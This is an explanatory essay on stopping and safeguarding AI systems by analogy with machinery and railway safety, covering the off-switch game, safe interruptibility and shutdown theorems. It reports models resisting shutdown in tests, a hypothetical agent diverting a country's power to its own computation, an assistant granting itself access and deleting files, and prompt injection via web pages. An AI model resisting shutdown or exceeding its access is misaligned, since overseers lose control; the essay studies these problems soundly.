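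Anthropic did something similar on a large scale in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers and gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which Perez describes as the same model with some safeguards lifted.

An exemption can keep some protection in place. When a fitter needs to adjust a machine with its guard open, a key switch can put it into a setting mode. The machine then moves only while he holds down a control, and it moves slowly to protect him if something goes wrong. For the toxicologist, the provider could raise the threshold for questions about poisons and leave every other subject unchanged. It could keep a record of her flagged replies for later review and still block the few kinds of content that no customer needs from a chatbot, such as instructions for mass-casualty weapons.

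The exemption should belong to a named person and expire unless that person renews it. If a university department shares one exempt account, the provider can't tell a toxicologist from a student who has borrowed her password, and a single misuse may force the provider to cut off the whole department.

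## Where the comparison with machines breaks

Machinery standards deal mainly with people who bypass a safeguard for convenience, such as an operator who tapes over a door sensor to clear a jam quickly but doesn't want to get hurt. They fit a chatbot poorly when the user wants the harm that the classifier is there to prevent, as when someone borrows a toxicologist's account to plan a poisoning. The standards also fit poorly in several other places, though machine designers have usually faced a milder form of each problem.

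### When the user is the attacker

The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 requires designers to consider foreseeable misuse and cyber threats but lets them leave out illegal misuse. An attempt to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions could arguably fall into any of these three categories.

Every provider of a public chatbot knows that some users will ask for help poisoning someone, but the provider can't handle this the way designers normally handle foreseeable misuse, which is by removing the reason for it. ISO's list of reasons people defeat safeguards includes a safeguard that "prevents a task or operation from being performed", and in that case the designer can look for a safer way to do the task. There is no safer way to do what the poisoner wants, because the task is to harm someone.

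Illegality is a poor test too. Asking a question usually breaks no law, even if acting on the answer would.

Cyber threat is the best fit. ISO defines cybersecurity as protecting a machine's control system against unauthorized access or attack, and a note mentions "misdirection of the intended function", which fairly describes tricking a model. The fit is closest when the attacker isn't the user, for example when someone hides instructions in a web page that an agent will read. It is looser when the attacker is the user, because the provider has authorized him to type in the chat box. Many of the draft's measures, such as locking access ports and isolating the network, only keep out unauthorized people.

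The choice of category affects how much of the method a designer can borrow. According to the draft, a cyber breach "does not introduce new hazards" but can set off hazardous events. Instructions for a poison are equally dangerous whether the model produces them by mistake or because someone manipulated it, so the designer can keep the list of hazards, their severity and the order of preference for safeguards.

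The probability estimates are much harder to keep, because an attacker looks for cases that past data don't cover. If the worst outcome is severe, the designer should assume that someone will eventually find such a case, and ask how much effort that would take. The ordinary estimates remain useful for hazards that nobody is trying to cause, such as a badly worded reply to a person in crisis.

Industrial plants have attackers too. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Perez recounts that its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency, and that it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Unlike a plant's attacker, a chatbot's attacker doesn't have to break in, because the provider invites the public to send it text.

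### Text that outlasts the stop

A press can't crush anyone once it has no power and its ram rests on a prop. Stopping a generative model only prevents it from adding more text. A set of instructions it has already generated can still work ten years after the model has gone out of service.

Some industrial hazards also outlast a stop. A toxic gas keeps spreading after the valve closes, and a steel fragment keeps flying after the ram stops. The usual answer is containment. For hazardous substances, ISO lists enclosing the machine under negative pressure, so that air leaks in rather than out, and drawing the fumes away through a filter. Perez lists a chemical plant's layers of protection as the operator's response to an alarm, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment. A hold-back buffer for model output belongs with physical containment.

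This answer works well before release but less well afterwards. Gas thins out as it spreads, but text can be copied in full any number of times. Leaking instructions to one reader can be nearly as bad as leaking them to a hundred if that reader publishes them, so a low leak rate is less reassuring for text than for gas.

People can sometimes make leaked text harmless by changing the thing it describes. If a chatbot reveals a password, the owner can replace it within minutes. If it describes a flaw in a program, the developer can issue a fix, and the text then endangers only people who haven't installed it. A person whose address is published can move house, but moving is expensive and disruptive. Nobody can change the chemistry that makes a poison work. For each hazard, a designer can ask who could make the leaked text useless and how long that would take. If nobody could, the service needs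 to hold the text back.

The effects of an agent's actions can persist too. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that controls a country's energy supply diverts power to its own computation and shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. Such a loss of water is realistic even without AI. A bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026. In Perez's scenario, a few days' supply of water in tanks would help more than a faster stop.

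### Harm without a fixed location

The safety distance for a light curtain is measured from the hazard zone, and a press's die is in the same place for every operator. Text has no equivalent fixed point. "Never mix bleach with ammonia, because they give off a poisonous gas" protects someone cleaning a bathroom and also informs someone who wants to make the gas. The words are identical, so a classifier can't tell the two cases apart without knowing something about the reader.

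Some machine hazards don't have a danger point either. Noise damages hearing gradually, depending on how loud it is and how long and how often someone is exposed. ISO distinguishes the emission value, which measures what a machine gives off, from the exposure value, which measures what a person receives. A provider could likewise judge the crisis conversation by everything the person has read as well as the latest reply.

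Noise has a unit, so engineers can measure it, add the noise of two machines together and calculate how long someone may safely work beside them. But nobody knows how many slightly discouraging replies add up to a dangerous one, and the number probably varies a lot from person to person. The provider can still look for signs of harm in what the person writes, but it has to use its judgement to interpret them.

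#### Several harmless steps

An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Suppose someone asks an assistant to tidy a shared folder. It archives some old files, removes duplicates, gives itself access to a locked subfolder to tidy that too, and deletes the files of an employee who has left, including the only copy of a contract. Perez calls this kind of system a "drifting assistant" and points out that no single step warrants a stop.

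A monitor that examines the whole sequence can do better. Perez cites a study in which one detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. In this example, such a monitor might raise an alert when the assistant changes its own access, before it deletes anything.

This works only if one monitor covers all the steps. A person collecting dangerous information can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' chatbots, so that no provider sees more than a harmless part. Workshops have a similar problem when two machines from different makers are each quiet enough alone but too loud together. The employer can measure the total noise in the room, but no one can check everything a person has asked every chatbot.

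A provider can treat some of the parts as hazards in themselves. This means refusing more questions that are harmless, so it makes sense mainly where the assembled instructions could kill many people. For lesser harms, the provider will probably have to accept that it can't stop someone from assembling the parts elsewhere.

### A system that can anticipate its stop

A falling ram resists a stop only through its momentum. An agent with a goal may have a reason to avoid being stopped, because it can't finish the task once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Words such as "prefer" and "want" describe how such an agent behaves and don't imply that it has feelings.

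In tests, some models have acted to avoid being shut down, even when instructed to allow it. Perez warns that these tests rely on stylized dilemmas, that the models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a leading study used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that clearer instructions later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. The tests show that the behaviour is possible, but they don't show that most agents would resist a stop.

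#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) can help explain when an agent would have a reason to accept a stop. It analyses a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to benefit the human but isn't certain what would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives her a chance to switch it off.

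Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person supervising it and a 40% chance of being worth −10. She knows which it is, and would stop the robot if the action were bad.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by waiting, so it has a reason to leave the off switch working. Waiting gains 4 over acting at once, which is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

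If *U* is the value of the action and the human always chooses correctly, the robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of two amounts:

E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0) and E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0).

Here the robot gains 6 by waiting instead of switching itself off, and 4 by waiting instead of acting. Its incentive to wait is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

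The robot waits because it can learn something about the action from her decision, not simply out of obedience. If the switch instead cut the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

#### What the result depends on

The human has to be a good judge. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*, so it is better than acting at once only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident.

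| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |

When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should wait for the human only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be. This is sometimes sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot would treat a competent adult the same way. A press's stop button works even if the person using it is mistaken.

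The constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that people make more mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

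Their result also assumes that her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it could find out in other ways, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

The human may also know less than the robot. A coding agent might know that an alarming command affects only a test copy, and expect a developer who can't see this to stop it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* models such differences in knowledge and finds that even an agent helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid being shut down. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain of learning what people prefer. The off-switch game therefore shows that accepting a stop can be rational, but it doesn't guarantee that a real agent will accept one.

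#### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person has to switch it off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Counting only these rewards, outdoor work earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers considered the outdoor work more important. In other circumstances a robot might learn to seek interruptions.

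Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as part of the task. The robot should then learn to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its estimate of what an action is worth. Two standard methods move that estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)
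- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the next action in the next situation. Q-learning uses the best next action, whatever the robot actually does. Sarsa uses the action the robot takes, even if a person forced it, so interruptions distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, including that the robot still gets enough chances to explore. A simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

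The proofs don't cover the methods developers use to train language models, but the warehouse example is still a useful warning. A developer who scores every interrupted task as a failure may teach a coding agent to avoid whatever leads people to interrupt it, which could include asking for approval. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving the interrupted tasks out of the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

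#### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its work well. Three theorems suggest why such an agent is hard to design. They rest on conditions that look harmless, such as that an agent's preference between two options doesn't change when a third becomes available. Roughly, they state that:

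1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
2. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. A patient agent will pay a cost now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

Suppose an agent values staying on at 100, and interfering with its off button would raise its chance of staying on from 50% to 90%. Interfering would then gain it 40, so it would interfere if doing so lost it anything less than that. If it valued later gains at only a tenth as much, that threshold would fall to 4, but it would also be bad at long projects. The patience that makes an agent useful for such projects therefore also makes it harder to shut down.

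Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is itself information. Take the action from the off-switch game, with its 40% chance of harm, and suppose people ask for a stop in 90% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones. After a request, the chance of harm is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%.

The value of continuing falls from 2 to about −7, so the agent should stop even if it doesn't value obedience for its own sake. Thorstad adds that an agent might also care about respecting the request. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on walks but drops it when he asks.

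This reply is most convincing for the catastrophes Thorstad writes about, where a warning should carry a lot of weight, and weaker for routine work. If a coding agent starts out 99% sure that a change is correct, the same request raises the chance of harm from 1% to only about 8%. Continuing is still worth more than 8, so an agent reasoning this way would carry on.

#### Training an agent to accept the stop

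As Perez explains, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that an ordinary penalty for ignoring a stop command can't make disobedience unacceptable in every case. A penalty of 1,000 fails as soon as the agent expects to gain 1,001 by carrying on. The stop command has to rank above every other goal, however large the expected gain.

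Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to remove the preference for staying on by training agents in simple computer games to be neutral between shorter and longer games. Thorstad objects that this neutrality can make an agent much less useful. In one example, an agent can collect more coins by extending a game from two steps to five. A neutral agent extends the game only half the time, and this would not change if the longer game offered far more coins.

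Vincent Conitzer proposes the opposite, an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. While it is too weak to switch itself off, it pursues a secondary goal of doing useful work. If it becomes capable enough to defeat its containment, it shuts itself down, like a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Perez notes that the scheme also depends on developers then stopping work on stronger AI, which no engineer can guarantee.

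Machine designers have long dealt with operators who anticipate a stop and work around it. They make safeguards hard to defeat and give operators less reason to defeat them, and both remedies also suit AI agents. Developers can put the halt in software that the agent can't change, so that it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation, and they can avoid training methods that penalize the agent for being interrupted. But the agent's preferences still matter, because an agent with a reason to avoid the stop is more likely to find a weakness in it.

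### One system, several owners

A press normally belongs to one company, which can stop all of it, but an agent's work may depend on several companies. Suppose a furniture retailer's purchasing agent, which uses one company's model and runs on another company's servers, orders 5,000 chairs through a supplier's agent. The retailer notices that it needed only 500 and halts its agent, but the supplier's agent goes on buying timber and booking lorries. The model company and the server company could each cut off part of the retailer's system, but neither could cancel the supplier's timber orders.

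*Human Control* (2023) counts an AI system as shut down only if any subagents have shut down too. This definition doesn't quite cover the supplier's agent, which is still carrying out the retailer's order but isn't the retailer's subagent. According to Perez, no single developer, user company or infrastructure operator has the ability or the legal authority to stop such a system entirely.

Factories also link machines, and ISO allows designers to divide an assembly of machines into stop zones. It must be obvious which machines and stop buttons belong to each zone, and nothing in a running zone may create a hazard in a zone that someone has stopped for repairs. This works because one designer can be responsible for the connections between zones, but a retailer and a supplier whose agents interact have probably never discussed how those agents should stop.

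#### Stopping a train safely

Railways are a closer comparison because stopping one train can put others in danger. The train behind may hit it, so somebody has to warn the second driver. Perez describes how London's Metropolitan Railway did this in 1898. The guard at the back of a stopped train walked at least three-quarters of a mile back along the line, unless he reached a signal box first. On the way he clipped small explosive charges to the rail that went off when a wheel passed over them. A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If he received no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

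The rule about silence makes stopping the default, as an expiring permission does for an agent, and it would suit the chair order well. The supplier's agent could ask the retailer for confirmation before each expensive step, such as buying the timber, and wait if no answer came. If the retailer halted, the supplier's agent would then wait before the next expensive step, even if the retailer had forgotten the order.

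The railway also gave many people the authority to warn a train. Engine drivers, guards and gatekeepers all had to carry the charges on duty. Companies should be more careful about copying this, because placing a charge meant going to the track, whereas a competitor could send the supplier a false halt message from anywhere. So the supplier's agent should check that a halt comes from the company that placed the order.

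Faster trains needed longer warning distances, which eventually made the charges impractical. A guard walking at three miles an hour took fifteen minutes to cover three-quarters of a mile. Radio and telephones took over part of the job. Crews could also clip a wire across both rails, which made the signalling system register that section of track as occupied and automatically turn the signals behind the train to danger.

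A retailer that telephones its suppliers one by one after halting an agent is much like the guard walking back along the line. A shared record of live orders, which every company's agent checked before each step, would work more like the wire across the rails. Rival companies would have to agree on its format and on who may change an entry. Railways could impose a common rule book on their own staff, but no one has that authority over all the companies whose agents deal with each other. Until such a record exists, the retailer can specify in its contracts who at the supplier must accept a halt and how long an order stays valid without confirmation.
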